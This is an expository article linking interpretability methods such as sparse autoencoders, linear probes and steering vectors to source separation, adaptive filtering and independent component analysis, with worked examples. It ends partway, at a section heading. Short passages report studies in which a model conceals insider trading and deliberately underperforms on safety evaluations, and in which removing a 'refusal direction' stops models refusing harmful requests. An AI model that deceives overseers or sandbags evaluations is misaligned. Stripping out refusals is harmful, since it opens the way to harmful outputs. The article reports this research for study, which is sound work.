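# Source separation, sparse coding and adaptive filtering as precursors to interpretability

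## The common problem of recovering hidden components from mixtures

Source separation is the recovery of original signals from recordings that mix them together. Audio engineers face this problem when several people talk at once. Neuroscientists face it because an electrode on the scalp picks up a weighted sum of the activity of many brain areas. More recently, researchers in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, have taken on a problem of the same mathematical form. They try to recover separate properties of a text from a language model's intermediate results, which are long lists of numbers. A single number often reflects several unrelated properties.

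### Two speakers and two microphones

Two people talk at the same time in a room, and two microphones stand at different distances from them. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, a tutorial on the subject, write the recordings as:

x₁ = a₁₁s₁ + a₁₂s₂

x₂ = a₂₁s₁ + a₂₂s₂

Here s₁ and s₂ are the voices at one instant (the sources), x₁ and x₂ are the recorded values, and the four numbers a are weights that depend on the distances. The compact form is x = As, where the mixing matrix A contains the weights. Real microphones add noise n, so the fuller model is x = As + n. Hyvärinen and Oja leave the noise out because they consider the noise-free model difficult enough to estimate.

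One of their examples has a mixing matrix A with rows (2, 3) and (2, 1). Suppose that at one instant the first voice, s₁, has the value 3 and the second, s₂, has the value 1. The first microphone records 2×3 + 3×1 = 9, and the second records 2×3 + 1×1 = 7. An engineer who knows the weights can subtract the second recording from the first, which leaves 2s₂ = 2, so s₂ is 1 and s₁ must be 3. In matrix terms, the engineer multiplies the recordings by the inverse of A, the unmixing matrix W, whose rows are (−0.25, 0.75) and (0.5, −0.5). Any noise in the recordings is also multiplied by W, so if the first microphone reads 9.4 instead of 9, the estimates are 2.9 and 1.2.

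In the blind version of the problem, the weights are also unknown. The recordings 9 and 7 then give two equations with six unknowns (two voices and four weights). A longer recording does not help by itself, because each new instant adds two equations but also two unknown voice values. The missing constraints have to come from assumptions about the sources.

Even with good assumptions, the recordings cannot determine the scale, sign or order of the sources. Doubling the first voice from 3 to 6 and halving its weights from 2 to 1 still gives recordings of 6 + 3 = 9 and 6 + 1 = 7. Changing the original voice to −3 and its weights to −2 also gives 9 and 7. Swapping the two speakers along with their columns of weights leaves the recordings unchanged too. More data cannot resolve these ambiguities, because only the products of weights and voices reach the microphones. Researchers usually fix the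 scale by setting the variance of each source to one, but this leaves the sign undetermined. The sign hardly matters for audio, since a voice sounds the same with its waveform upside down.

A more serious ambiguity is that a recovered "source" can itself be a mixture. If the first "source" is the sum of the two voices, 4, the second is still 1, and the rows of weights are (2, 1) and (2, −1), the recordings are again 9 and 7. More generally, *Beyond Vintage Rotation* (2026), a statistics paper on sparse representations, states that the model stays the same under any invertible transformation of the sources if the mixing matrix changes to compensate. Assuming that the sources are independent rules out the false answer here, because the sum of two voices carries information about each of them. *Independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen, 2013), a review, gives three conditions that together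 leave only order, sign and scale undetermined: the sources are independent of one another, their values do not follow the Gaussian bell curve, and the mixing matrix is square and invertible. Statisticians call a model identifiable when only one answer fits the data, apart from such trivial changes.

### The same equation inside a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) studied a layer of 512 neurons in a small model, so each token's activation there had 512 numbers. One of those neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

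Many interpretability researchers therefore look for features: properties that the network represents, usually modelled as directions in the space of activations and not as single neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, described an activation as a sum in which every feature present contributes its own direction, multiplied by its strength. With the directions as the columns of a matrix D and the strengths in a list f, the activation is

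x ≈ Df + b

where b is a constant offset. Subtract the offset and this is the microphone equation, with features in place of voices. Bricken and colleagues wrote of their own version that the decomposition "is not new" and that dictionary learning, an older branch of signal processing, commonly uses it. The linearity covers less than it may seem to. A feature such as "this passage is in Korean" is a complicated, nonlinear function of the text, and only the last step, from features to activation, has to be a weighted sum.

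Sound waves add up for physical reasons, and the speakers exist whether or not anyone separates their voices. But it is a hypothesis that a network contains features at all, and another that they add up. Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether models really consist of features or features are just a convenient description after the fact.

The number of components differs too. The basic microphone model has as many microphones as speakers, but Elhage and colleagues proposed that a neural network can store more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions, which they call superposition. To show this was possible, they trained very small networks to compress five artificial features into two numbers and reconstruct all five. When the features were active most of the time, the networks kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When the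 features were mostly zero, the networks stored more of them, with some interference between them.

An example with three features in two dimensions shows why it matters that features are rarely on. Their directions are 120 degrees apart, and each feature has strength 1 when it is on. If only the first is on, projecting the activation onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative values to zero recovers the right answer. If the first two are on together, the projection onto each of their directions is 0.5, half the true strength. If all three are on, they cancel, and the activation is zero, just as it is when none are on.

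That large language models rely on superposition is still a hypothesis. If they do, we would expect some neurons to respond to several unrelated things, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that such neurons do not by themselves show that superposition is the cause. Bricken and colleagues worked out a case with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each with a different correct next token. The model's prediction error is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the neuron that responds to two features even though no directions overlap.

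Under superposition, the mixing matrix has more columns than rows, so it has no inverse. Recovery is possible only if the features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, assumes the mixing matrix is known. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) calls this assumption unrealistic for neural networks, where the matrix must also be estimated from the data.

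A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation into a long list of numbers called latents, most of which are zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction for each active latent. Researchers train the two parts together to rebuild the activation accurately with few active latents.

The order, sign and scale of an SAE's latents are as arbitrary as those of the sources recovered in the microphone example. The order depends on the training run. Researchers typically fix the scale by giving every decoder column length one, and common SAE designs settle the sign by assumption, since they allow only non-negative latents. Worse ambiguities are still possible. The same SAE, trained from different random starting points, can arrive at very different features from the same data. This finding motivates *A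 Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026), which treats ICA, dictionary learning and the extraction of features from networks as one statistical problem.

### Four assumptions

Two quantities are independent if the value of one gives no information about the other. Formally, their joint distribution equals the product of their separate distributions. The rolls of two dice are independent, and the voices of two people in separate conversations are roughly so. The voices of two people talking to each other are dependent, because one person tends to fall silent when the other speaks. Zero correlation is a weaker condition than independence. In an example from Hyvärinen's review, a point lands with equal probability on (−1, 0), (1, 0), (0, −1) or (0, 1). Its coordinates have zero correlation, but anyone who learns that the first is −1 knows that the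 second is 0. Mixing independent voices creates dependence between the recordings. With the weights used earlier and voices of limited loudness, the first microphone's signal reaches its maximum only when both voices are at theirs, which determines what the second microphone records.

Mixing is linear if every measurement is a weighted sum of the sources, so that doubling one source doubles its contribution regardless of the others. Sound in air mixes linearly at ordinary volumes. An overloaded microphone is not linear, because once its output has reached its maximum, a louder voice adds nothing. Echoes do add up, but they are delayed copies of the voices, and the simple equation leaves delays out. For language models, Barez and colleagues separate a strong hypothesis, that linear directions are the best representation of every concept, from a weak one that covers only some concepts. They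 find support for the weak hypothesis and substantial evidence against the strong one.

A signal is stationary if its statistics stay the same over time. The hum of a fan is nearly stationary, but speech is not, because it alternates between vowels, consonants and pauses. Hyvärinen and Oja implicitly assume stationarity in the microphone model when they drop the time index and treat each instant as another sample of the same random variables. The weights must also stay constant, but they change when a speaker walks across the room. In text, token position corresponds to time. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found in *Priors in Time* that activations late in a passage take more dimensions to describe than early ones, but the standard SAE training objective treats all positions alike.

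Sparsity means that only a few sources are active at any moment. A simple piano tune uses only a few of the 88 keys at a time, whereas most of an orchestra plays at once in the loudest bars of a symphony. A property of text such as "written in Korean" also counts as sparse, because it is absent from most English-language collections. Not everything that SAEs find is sparse. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that latents active on more than a tenth of all tokens are genuine features.

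Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for components that are as statistically independent as possible. It assumes that the sources are independent and, in its basic form, needs as many measurements as sources. Sparse coding can recover more sources than measurements if few sources are active at once. Sparsity can also help in the nonlinear version of ICA. According to *Complete or Sparse* (2026), recent theory for that version identifies the hidden variables only up to an arbitrary linear transformation, which would leave nearly every neuron responding to a blend of them. The paper adds sparse hidden variables and non-negative activations to the model, and proves that under these conditions individual neurons in the statistically best code follow individual variables. The theorem assumes an idealised source of data, so its relevance to real networks depends on how well they fit the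 conditions.

### Four traditions and their vocabulary

The older work falls into four traditions. Adaptive filtering, from about 1960, computes weighted sums and continually adjusts the weights to reduce the error against a reference signal. Blind source separation, from the 1980s, needs no reference signal, and its most widely used method became independent component analysis (ICA). Sparse coding came out of neuroscience in the 1990s, when Bruno Olshausen and David Field decomposed photographs of natural scenes into components that resembled the responses of cells in the visual cortex. Dictionary learning, from about 2000, is the signal-processing counterpart of sparse coding. It learns a set of directions, called atoms, from data so that each signal can be rebuilt from a few of them.

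The terms of source separation have close equivalents in interpretability.

| In the equation | Source separation | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| x | measurement | activation |
| s | source | feature (an SAE's estimate of it is a latent) |
| A | mixing matrix | decoder matrix |
| one column of A | weights of one source | feature direction, or atom |
| W | unmixing matrix | encoder |
| n | noise | reconstruction error |

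The unmixing matrix and the encoder match least closely. In the square, noise-free case, W is the inverse of A. An SAE's encoder has its own trained weights, followed by a nonlinear step that sets many values to zero, and it need not be the inverse of the decoder. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026), which applies ICA to the activations of three language models, uses two terms that fit both methods: a reading map takes an activation to component scores, and a writing map takes the scores back to an activation. The reconstruction error in the last row also differs from noise in the engineer's sense, because it contains everything the dictionary failed to capture, some of which may matter to the network.

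A link between two methods counts as a documented borrowing if the later work cites the earlier one or shares authors with it. Bricken and colleagues' use of dictionary learning qualifies, as does Liu and Han's use of FastICA, a standard ICA algorithm from 1999. Some citations are weaker evidence than others. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) cites a 1999 paper on dictionary design by Kjersti Engan and colleagues, which shows that the older work was familiar but is little evidence of how much of the argument came from it. Two methods have a shared ancestor if both descend from the same older work, as adaptive filters and linear probes (simple classifiers or regressions that researchers train to read a property from activations) both descend from least-squares fitting. If no citation, shared author or common origin connects two methods,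 the link is only a resemblance, even if their equations match exactly.

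## Adaptive filters and linear probes

Adaptive filtering is the oldest of these traditions, and unlike blind separation, it gives the engineer a second signal to check the output against. Like an adaptive filter, a linear probe computes a weighted sum, but its inputs are the numbers in a network's activation and its target is a property of the text or image, such as whether a sentence is true. *Understanding Intermediate Layers Using Linear Classifier Probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) fitted probes to the layers of image classifiers. By then, engineers had worked with adaptive filters for more than fifty years and knew several ways the weights can mislead.

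### The least-mean-squares rule

Widrow and Hoff (1960), in *Adaptive Switching Circuits*, described Adaline (for "adaptive linear"), a machine that learned to classify simple patterns. An operator set a pattern on a four-by-four grid of switches, each worth +1 or −1, and the machine computed a weighted sum of the sixteen values plus an adjustable constant. Another switch gave the desired answer, and a meter showed the error. The operator then changed the sixteen weights and the constant by the same amount, each in the direction that reduced the error. If the output was 3.4 too low, the constant and every weight with an input of +1 went up by 0.2, and every weight with an input of −1 went down by 0.2, which raised the output by 17 × 0.2 = 3.4. Correcting the output for one pattern made the outputs for the others slightly worse, so the operator kept going through the patterns until the errors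 were small. In one experiment, Adaline learned to place six patterns, versions of the letters T, G and F, at +60, 0 and −60 on the meter.

The general form of the rule, least mean squares (LMS), is

w ← w + μ·e·x

where x is the list of inputs, w the list of weights, e the desired output minus the actual one, and μ the step size. Adaline's step size was 1/17. The squared error falls fastest when the weights move in the direction e·x, so each step is gradient descent on the current error alone, and the algorithm needs no stored data. Peng and Vidal (2025), in *Mathematics of Continual Learning*, describe the same step in another way: it is the smallest change to the weights that shrinks the current error by a chosen fraction.

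An engineer who knew the statistics of the signals could compute the best weights directly. With one input, the weight that gives the lowest mean squared error is the covariance of input and target divided by the variance of the input. With several inputs it is

w = R⁻¹p

where R is the covariance matrix of the inputs and p lists the covariance of each input with the target. This is the Wiener solution, after Norbert Wiener, who worked out the optimum for continuous signals in the 1940s. LMS approaches it but does not settle there, because each new error moves the weights again. Widrow and Hoff measured the cost as "misadjustment", the fractional rise in mean squared error over the best fixed weights, and showed that faster adaptation makes the weights noisier. Strictly, as Widrow, Duvall and colleagues (1982), in *Signal Cancellation Phenomena in Adaptive Antennas*, point out, the filter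 reaches the Wiener solution only in the limit as the step size goes to zero. Engineers accept some misadjustment because a filter that still moves can follow a changing signal.

A linear probe fitted by ordinary least squares has exactly the weights of a Wiener filter whose inputs are the activations and whose target is the property being probed. Widrow and Hoff's rule of thumb was to train on several times as many patterns as there are inputs. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, that means well over ten thousand labelled texts. Researchers often have far fewer and compensate by penalizing large weights.

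### The noise canceller and its leak

*Adaptive noise cancelling* (Widrow, Glover and colleagues, 1975) describes the best-known use of LMS, a noise canceller. Suppose a pilot's microphone picks up speech s plus engine noise n, and a second microphone near the engine records a reference. The noise reaches the two microphones by different paths, so subtracting the reference directly would not remove it. An adaptive filter reshapes the reference into an estimate y of the noise in the main recording, and the canceller subtracts y from that recording.

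The canceller treats its own output, s + n − y, as the error because there is no clean recording of the speech to use as a target. If the speech is uncorrelated with the noise and with the reference, the average power of the output is the power of s plus the power of n − y. The filter cannot change the power of s, so the weights that minimise the total power also minimise the remaining noise.

The argument fails if some speech leaks into the reference. Let the main input be s + n and the reference n + 0.5s, with s and n independent and of variance one. The covariance of the two inputs is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the variance of the reference is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so the Wiener weight is 1.5/1.25 = 1.2. The output is

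(s + n) − 1.2(n + 0.5s) = 0.4s − 0.2n

The signal-to-noise ratio, measured in power, has risen from 1 to 0.16/0.04 = 4, but the speech has lost 60% of its amplitude. A weight of exactly 1 would have been better for a listener because it removes all the noise and leaves 0.5s. But 0.5s has a power of 0.25 and 0.4s − 0.2n has a power of 0.2, so minimising power produces the noisier output.

The ratio of 4 follows a general law. *Background noise reduction using adaptive noise cancellation determined by the cross-correlation*, by Spalt, Fuller and Brooks, states that at each frequency the output's signal-to-noise ratio is the inverse of the reference's. Here the reference's ratio is 0.25. If the leak were four times as strong, making the reference n + 2s, the reference's ratio would be 4 and the output's would be 0.25, which is worse than the untreated recording.

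Spalt and colleagues encountered this problem in wind tunnels. A reference microphone far from the main one records noise that no longer matches the noise at the main one, while a nearby microphone also picks up the sound under study. The two sounds arrive with different delays, so Spalt and colleagues restrict the filter to delays at which only the background noise is correlated between the microphones. In a simulation, this preserved the wanted sound, which the classical canceller weakened, although the recovery was incomplete. The method works only if the delays are far enough apart.

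Even with a clean reference, an adaptive filter can remove part of the signal it is meant to keep. In *SISO and SIMO Accompaniment Cancellation for Live Solo Recordings*, Gorlow, Ramona and Pachet (2016) tried to isolate a student's jazz guitar from a backing track played aloud by a computer. The reference was the track itself, so it contained no guitar. But in any finite stretch of music, the solo and the accompaniment are correlated to some degree by chance, so the filter subtracts part of the solo. Gorlow and colleagues concluded that adaptive filters were unsuitable for music, and got better results with Wiener filters computed over short windows in separate frequency bands.

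Fast adaptation causes a further loss. Widrow and colleagues showed in 1982 that when the reference is a pure tone, the canceller removes a band of frequencies around that tone from the wanted signal, even though the signal and the tone are uncorrelated. The band's width is proportional to the step size, and the width measured in their experiment was within about 2% of the prediction. They also described how an adaptive antenna can lose the signal even when it adapts perfectly. The antenna must keep a gain of one in the direction of a friendly transmitter and otherwise minimise its output power. If a jammer in another direction broadcasts a strong tone at the friendly signal's frequency, the antenna minimises power by letting in a small amount of the jammer's tone, with the strength and timing needed to cancel the signal. The output power then drops to zero, while the gain towards the friendly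 transmitter remains one.

The leaky canceller has the same form as the two-microphone problem, with a mixing matrix whose rows are (1, 1) and (0.5, 1). When both recordings contain both sources, the distinction between main input and reference is of little use, and several of the remedies that Spalt and colleagues list are designed to produce two uncorrelated outputs. *Noninvasive Fetal Electrocardiogram Extraction* (Zarzoso and Nandi, 2001) compares blind source separation with Widrow's canceller on the same task, extracting a fetus's heartbeat from electrodes on the mother's skin.

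### Inputs that vary too little

A filter can also have the right output but the wrong weights. If two inputs are always equal and the correct weights are (1, 0), the weights (0, 1) and (50, −49) give the same output. LMS adds the same amount to both weights at every step, so it corrects their sum but not their difference. Small disturbances can then increase the difference without causing an output error. If the second input later falls to 0.9 while the first stays at 1, the correct output is still 1, but the weights (50, −49) give 50 − 44.1 = 5.9.

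Engineers call inputs persistently exciting if they keep varying in every direction. Anderson (1985) showed in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* that without such inputs, several well-known algorithms for adaptive control can produce bursts, in which the system's variables flare up and then subside. The bursts subside because a control system's outputs affect its later inputs. A large error makes the inputs vary again, which lets the algorithm correct the weights. Then the system settles, the inputs stop varying, and the weights start to drift again. Espana and Praly (1993) studied bursts through the dynamics of the adaptive system, in which sensitivity to initial conditions and even chaos may play a part. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) described a slow drift that does not occur in feedback systems with fixed parameters, and connected it with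 small time lags that designers leave out of their models.

Peng and Vidal give a bound that shows how convergence depends on the variety of the inputs. It assumes that the inputs are independent and of length one, and that some set of weights fits the data perfectly. Each step then multiplies the expected squared distance from those weights by at most 1 − γ(2 − γ)λ, where γ is a step size between 0 and 2 and λ is the average squared component of the inputs in the direction where they vary least. With γ = 1, the bound falls by 10% per step when λ = 0.1 and by 0.1% when λ = 0.001. When λ = 0, it doesn't guarantee any progress.

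A finished probe has fixed weights, so it cannot burst, but it can still have the underlying defect. If two directions in activation space always move together in the training texts, the data do not determine which of them the probe should use. In the example above, a penalty on large weights would produce (0.5, 0.5). This compromise looks harmless until the probe is applied to texts in which only one of the two directions moves.

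### Filters and patterns

Even with plentiful, varied data and no leak, the weights of a good filter do not show where the signal is. *On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) makes this point about brain imaging, where neuroscientists train linear models to decode, say, what a person is looking at from many sensors at once. A plot of the model's weights can easily be mistaken for a map of the brain areas involved.

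Suppose one sensor records the signal plus a disturbance, x₁ = s + d, and a second records only the disturbance, x₂ = d. The best filter has weights (1, −1), because x₁ − x₂ = s. A map of these weights would show both sensors as equally important, even though the second contains no signal. The filter uses the second sensor to subtract the disturbance, as a noise canceller uses its reference microphone. The signal's pattern, meaning how strongly it appears at each sensor, is (1, 0).

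In terms of the microphone equation x = As, a filter is a row of the unmixing matrix W and a pattern is a column of the mixing matrix A. Haufe and colleagues showed that multiplying a filter's weights by the covariance matrix of the data, then dividing by the variance of the filter's output, gives the corresponding pattern. If s and d are independent with variance one, the covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0), and the output variance is 1, so the pattern is (1, 0). The conversion assumes that the part of the data the filter leaves out is uncorrelated with its output.

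For a least-squares probe, the same correction multiplies the weights, R⁻¹p, by the covariance matrix of the activations, R. The result is p, the covariance of each activation with the property. For a yes-or-no property, p is proportional to the mean activation of the "yes" texts minus the mean activation of the "no" texts. Interpretability researchers call this vector the difference of means and often compute it without training a probe. For probes trained in other ways, such as logistic regression, the equivalence is only approximate.

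The difference of means, however, includes some of the disturbance d when s and d are correlated in the training texts. If their covariance is 0.3, perhaps because the true sentences are also longer, the difference of means points along (1.3, 0.3). The filter (1, −1) still recovers s exactly.

### Reading, steering and erasing

If the aim is only to detect a property, the filter is the right tool, even if its weights don't resemble the pattern. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tested probes on the language model Llama 3.3 70B in scenarios where it concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probes caught 95–99% of the deceptive ones. They still judged this insufficient as a robust defence. The result shows that deception can be read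 from the activations, but not which direction the model uses to represent it.

Concept activation vectors depend on that further step. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) introduced them in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They trained a linear classifier to separate activations of, for example, striped images from activations of random images. They then took its weights as the direction of "striped" and measured how much a small move in that direction changed the network's score for "zebra". This can go wrong in the two-sensor example if the network's score is x₂, which depends only on the disturbance. Moving along the filter (1, −1) lowers the score, so the concept wrongly appears to matter. Moving along the pattern (1, 0) correctly leaves the score unchanged.

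Steering means adding a vector to the activations while a model runs, in order to change its behaviour. Erasure means removing a property from them. LEACE, a method of Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), erases a property so thoroughly that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess, and among linear edits with this guarantee it changes the activations least. For a single property it reads the value with the Wiener filter and subtracts that value along the pattern. The effects of the different edits on an activation (s + d, d) are:

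| Edit | Result | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Add the filter (1, −1) | (s + d + 1, d − 1) | s rises by 2 and d falls by 1 |
| Add the pattern (1, 0) | (s + d + 1, d) | s rises by 1 and d stays the same |
| Project out the filter direction | (d + s/2, d + s/2) | s is still partly readable |
| Project out the pattern direction | (0, d) | s is gone, and so is d from the first position |
| LEACE | (d, d) | s is gone and d is intact |

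The third row is surprising because deleting the direction that reads s perfectly still leaves half of s in each position. Even so, the pattern is not the right direction for every intervention. If a later layer reads the activation with the weights (1, −1), a vector along the filter will affect that layer more than a vector of the same length along the pattern, but it will also move the activation to values the disturbance would not normally produce. How a property appears in the data is a separate question from how later layers use it, which only experiments on the network can settle.

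### Tests on networks

The early experiments mostly favoured the difference of means for interventions. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) compared ways of finding a direction that separates true from false statements in language models. Difference-of-means probes generalised to new datasets about as well as the alternatives, and intervening along their directions changed the models' answers more. For each of 13 chat models, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) subtracted the mean activation for harmless requests from the mean for harmful ones in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Adding the resulting vector made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing its direction stopped them from refusing harmful ones.

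Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) tested the filter problem directly in *Navigating Neural Space* by replacing the classifier weights in concept activation vectors with patterns computed with Haufe's method. They used image models of several designs, trained on skin lesions, X-rays of children's hands and synthetic birds. The pattern-based vectors lay closer to the true concept direction and worked better for correcting models that relied on artefacts in the images. This is good evidence for image classifiers and visible, well-defined concepts, but concepts in language models rarely come with a known true direction to compare against.

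*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering methods, found that the difference of means was among the best methods for detecting concepts in language models, although in theory the filter should do better. A shortage of data may be one reason, because a filter requires an estimate of a whole covariance matrix, while the difference of means requires only two averages. In the benchmark's steering tests, prompting beat every method that edits activations.

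Wiener's own solution has also reached network activations. Ali, Zoabi and colleagues (2026), in *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression*, address models that describe images and sometimes mention objects that are not there. For each calibration image they take a truthful caption and a caption with invented objects, and record the activations for both. They treat the activation for the faulty caption as a truthful part plus a distortion, and multiply each direction by a gain

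τ² / (τ² + λ)

where τ² is the variance of the truthful part in that direction and λ the variance of the distortion. A direction with equal amounts of both keeps half its strength, and one with nine times as much distortion keeps a tenth. Earlier methods deleted the worst directions outright. The filter becomes part of the model's existing weights, so the edited model runs at its old speed, and Ali and colleagues report fewer invented objects across four models.

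Ali and colleagues depart from Wiener's theory by raising the gain to a power α, typically between 1 and 100, to allow for errors in the estimated variances. Only α = 1 gives Wiener's optimum. At α = 10, a direction with equal signal and distortion keeps about a thousandth of its strength, so it is nearly deleted.

Ali and colleagues also assume that the truthful activation and the distortion are uncorrelated, which is another form of the canceller's leakage condition. But they define the distortion as the faulty activation minus the truthful one, so it contains the truthful activation with a minus sign. Suppose that in some direction both activations have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The distortion then has variance 0.4 and a covariance of −0.2 with the truthful activation. The best gain is 0.8, but the formula gives 1/1.4, about 0.71, and so suppresses too much. If the correlation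 is only 0.2, the best gain is 0.2, but the formula gives 1/2.6, about 0.38, and suppresses too little. They give the exact formula for the correlated case and report an empirical check of their approximation.

### How far the descent is documented

The best-documented route is through brain imaging. *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2018) extended the argument about filters and patterns from linear models to deep networks. Sven Dähne co-wrote both that paper and Haufe's. Been Kim co-wrote the 2018 paper and the one that introduced concept activation vectors, yet those vectors use classifier weights without the correction. Pahde and colleagues then built explicitly on Haufe's work.

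Ali and colleagues name classical Wiener filtering as their inspiration, so theirs is also a documented borrowing, although they compute the filter once and do not adapt it. In *The Neural Echo*, Wang, Gaa and colleagues (2026) borrow the impulse response, which is a filter's output when the input is a single spike. For any one image, they rewrite an image-denoising network as a matrix applied to that image, plus a constant. Each column of the matrix shows how the brightness of one input pixel spreads across the output, and each row shows which input pixels contribute to one output pixel. Their experiments suggest that the network weights pixels by closeness in position and brightness, much as a classical denoising filter does. Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a classifier's decision, are a special case of this analysis.

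LMS and linear probes both derive from least-squares fitting, which goes back to Gauss. Peng and Vidal make the fullest case for a closer link between adaptive filtering and modern machine learning, but they focus on continual learning rather than interpretability. Continual learning attempts to train a model on a series of tasks without losing the earlier ones. They match LMS and three more elaborate adaptive filters with recent methods for preventing this forgetting, and call the connections "deep yet often overlooked". They also recount that Widrow took up adaptive filtering only after failing to find a way to train networks with several layers. The engineers' results on leakage and bursting apply to probes because the equations are the same, but they appear to have had no documented influence on interpretability.

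## Independent component analysis, from microphones to language models

A noise canceller needs a clean reference, which is unavailable when every recording contains every source. ICA relies on the statistics of the sources instead. Engineers and statisticians developed the method between 1982 and 1999. Researchers applied it to word counts in 2010 and to language model activations in 2023, when it did worse than SAEs in a comparison that has since been questioned.

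### From muscle signals to FastICA

The problem first came up in 1982 in the study of muscles, according to a 2001 textbook by Hyvärinen, Oja and Juha Karhunen. Two kinds of sensory signal come from a contracting muscle, and in a simplified model each is a weighted sum of the joint's angle and speed. The nervous system must recover angle and speed from the two sums, although the weights are unknown.

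Jeanny Hérault and Christian Jutten proposed a small self-adjusting network for this and developed it in papers from 1985 to 1991. Each output is one recording minus a weighted copy of the other output:

y₁ = x₁ − m₁₂y₂

y₂ = x₂ − m₂₁y₁

The circuit resembles two noise cancellers that use each other's output as the reference. Under the LMS rule, m₁₂ would change in proportion to y₁y₂ and settle once the outputs were uncorrelated, but many incorrect separations also produce uncorrelated outputs. Hérault and Jutten therefore applied nonlinear functions to the outputs before multiplying them, for example cubing one and taking the arctangent of the other. If the sources have symmetric distributions, the average of this product is zero when the outputs are independent, but usually not when they are merely uncorrelated.

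*Independent component analysis, A new concept?* (Comon, 1994) formally defined the method as finding the linear transformation that minimises the statistical dependence between the components. Comon measured dependence by mutual information, which is zero only when the components are independent, and approximated it with cumulants, a family of statistics that includes variance and kurtosis. He presented ICA as an extension of principal component analysis (PCA), which finds uncorrelated directions of greatest variance but does not account for dependence beyond correlation.

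ICA remained a small field until Bell and Sejnowski (1995) separated mixtures of up to ten speakers in *An Information-Maximization Approach to Blind Separation and Blind Deconvolution*. Their algorithm, Infomax, passes each unmixed signal through an S-shaped function and adjusts the weights to maximise the joint entropy of the outputs, which measures how unpredictable they are together. Entropy is highest when each output is spread evenly over its range and none helps to predict another. Hyvärinen and Oja note that Infomax is equivalent to fitting the ICA model by maximum likelihood, provided that the S-curves match the distributions of the sources. A rough match is enough, but assuming heavy tails when the sources have light ones gives completely wrong results.

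Hyvärinen's FastICA (1999) made large problems practical. It is the algorithm behind most of the work on language described below.

### Centring, whitening and rotation

Suppose the voices in the two-microphone example are independent and have variance one, and the mixing matrix has rows (2, 3) and (2, 1). The first step is to centre each recording by subtracting its average.

The second step, whitening, makes the recordings uncorrelated and gives each a variance of one. Their variances are 2² + 3² = 13 and 2² + 1² = 5, and their covariance is 2×2 + 3×1 = 7. Subtracting 7/5 = 1.4 times the second recording from the first removes the correlation (1.4 is the Wiener weight for predicting the first from the second). Dividing the second recording and this remainder by their standard deviations gives

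z₁ = (2s₁ + s₂)/√5

z₂ = (−s₁ + 2s₂)/√5

Both signals still contain both voices, but the unknown mixture is now a pure rotation, here by about 27 degrees, so there is one unknown angle instead of four unknown weights. With n recordings, whitening reduces the number of unknowns from n² to n(n − 1)/2. For the 768-dimensional activations of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, the number falls from about 590,000 to 295,000.

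The third step is to find the rotation, which ICA does by looking for the directions in which the data are least Gaussian. These directions should be the unmixed sources because, by the central limit theorem, a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to a Gaussian than the variables themselves. Correlations can't identify the rotation, because whitened data stay uncorrelated however they are rotated.

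Excess kurtosis measures the departure from a Gaussian. For a signal y with mean zero and variance one, it is the average of y⁴ minus 3. It has two convenient properties: the kurtosis of a sum of independent signals is the sum of their kurtoses, and multiplying a signal by a number a multiplies its kurtosis by a⁴. A projection of the whitened data at angle θ from the first source is s₁cos θ + s₂sin θ. If both sources have excess kurtosis κ, the projection has

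κ(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

The table gives its value for three kinds of source. The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak and heavy tails, and the uniform distribution has no tails.

| Sources | 0° (first source) | 27° (z₁) | 45° | 90° (second source) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, κ = 3 | 3 | 2.04 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Uniform, κ = −1.2 | −1.2 | −0.82 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| Gaussian, κ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the first two kinds, kurtosis is furthest from zero exactly when the projection recovers a source, so an algorithm can find the sources by rotating the projection until the absolute value of its kurtosis stops increasing.

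FastICA does this without a step size. Its kurtosis version replaces the current direction w with the average of z(w·z)³ minus 3w, then rescales it to length one. When the two sources have equal kurtosis, each step cubes the tangent of the angle between w and the nearer source. If w starts at z₁, this angle falls from 27 degrees to 7.1, then 0.11, then less than a millionth of a degree. The algorithm either searches for further components at right angles to those it has already found or rotates all the components together.

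Comon's criterion, minimising mutual information, also favours non-Gaussian components. A Gaussian variable has the highest entropy of any variable with the same variance, and a variable's negentropy is the amount by which its entropy falls below that maximum. Hyvärinen and Oja show that for uncorrelated components, minimising mutual information is the same as maximising the sum of their negentropies.

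### Gaussians, outliers and too many sources

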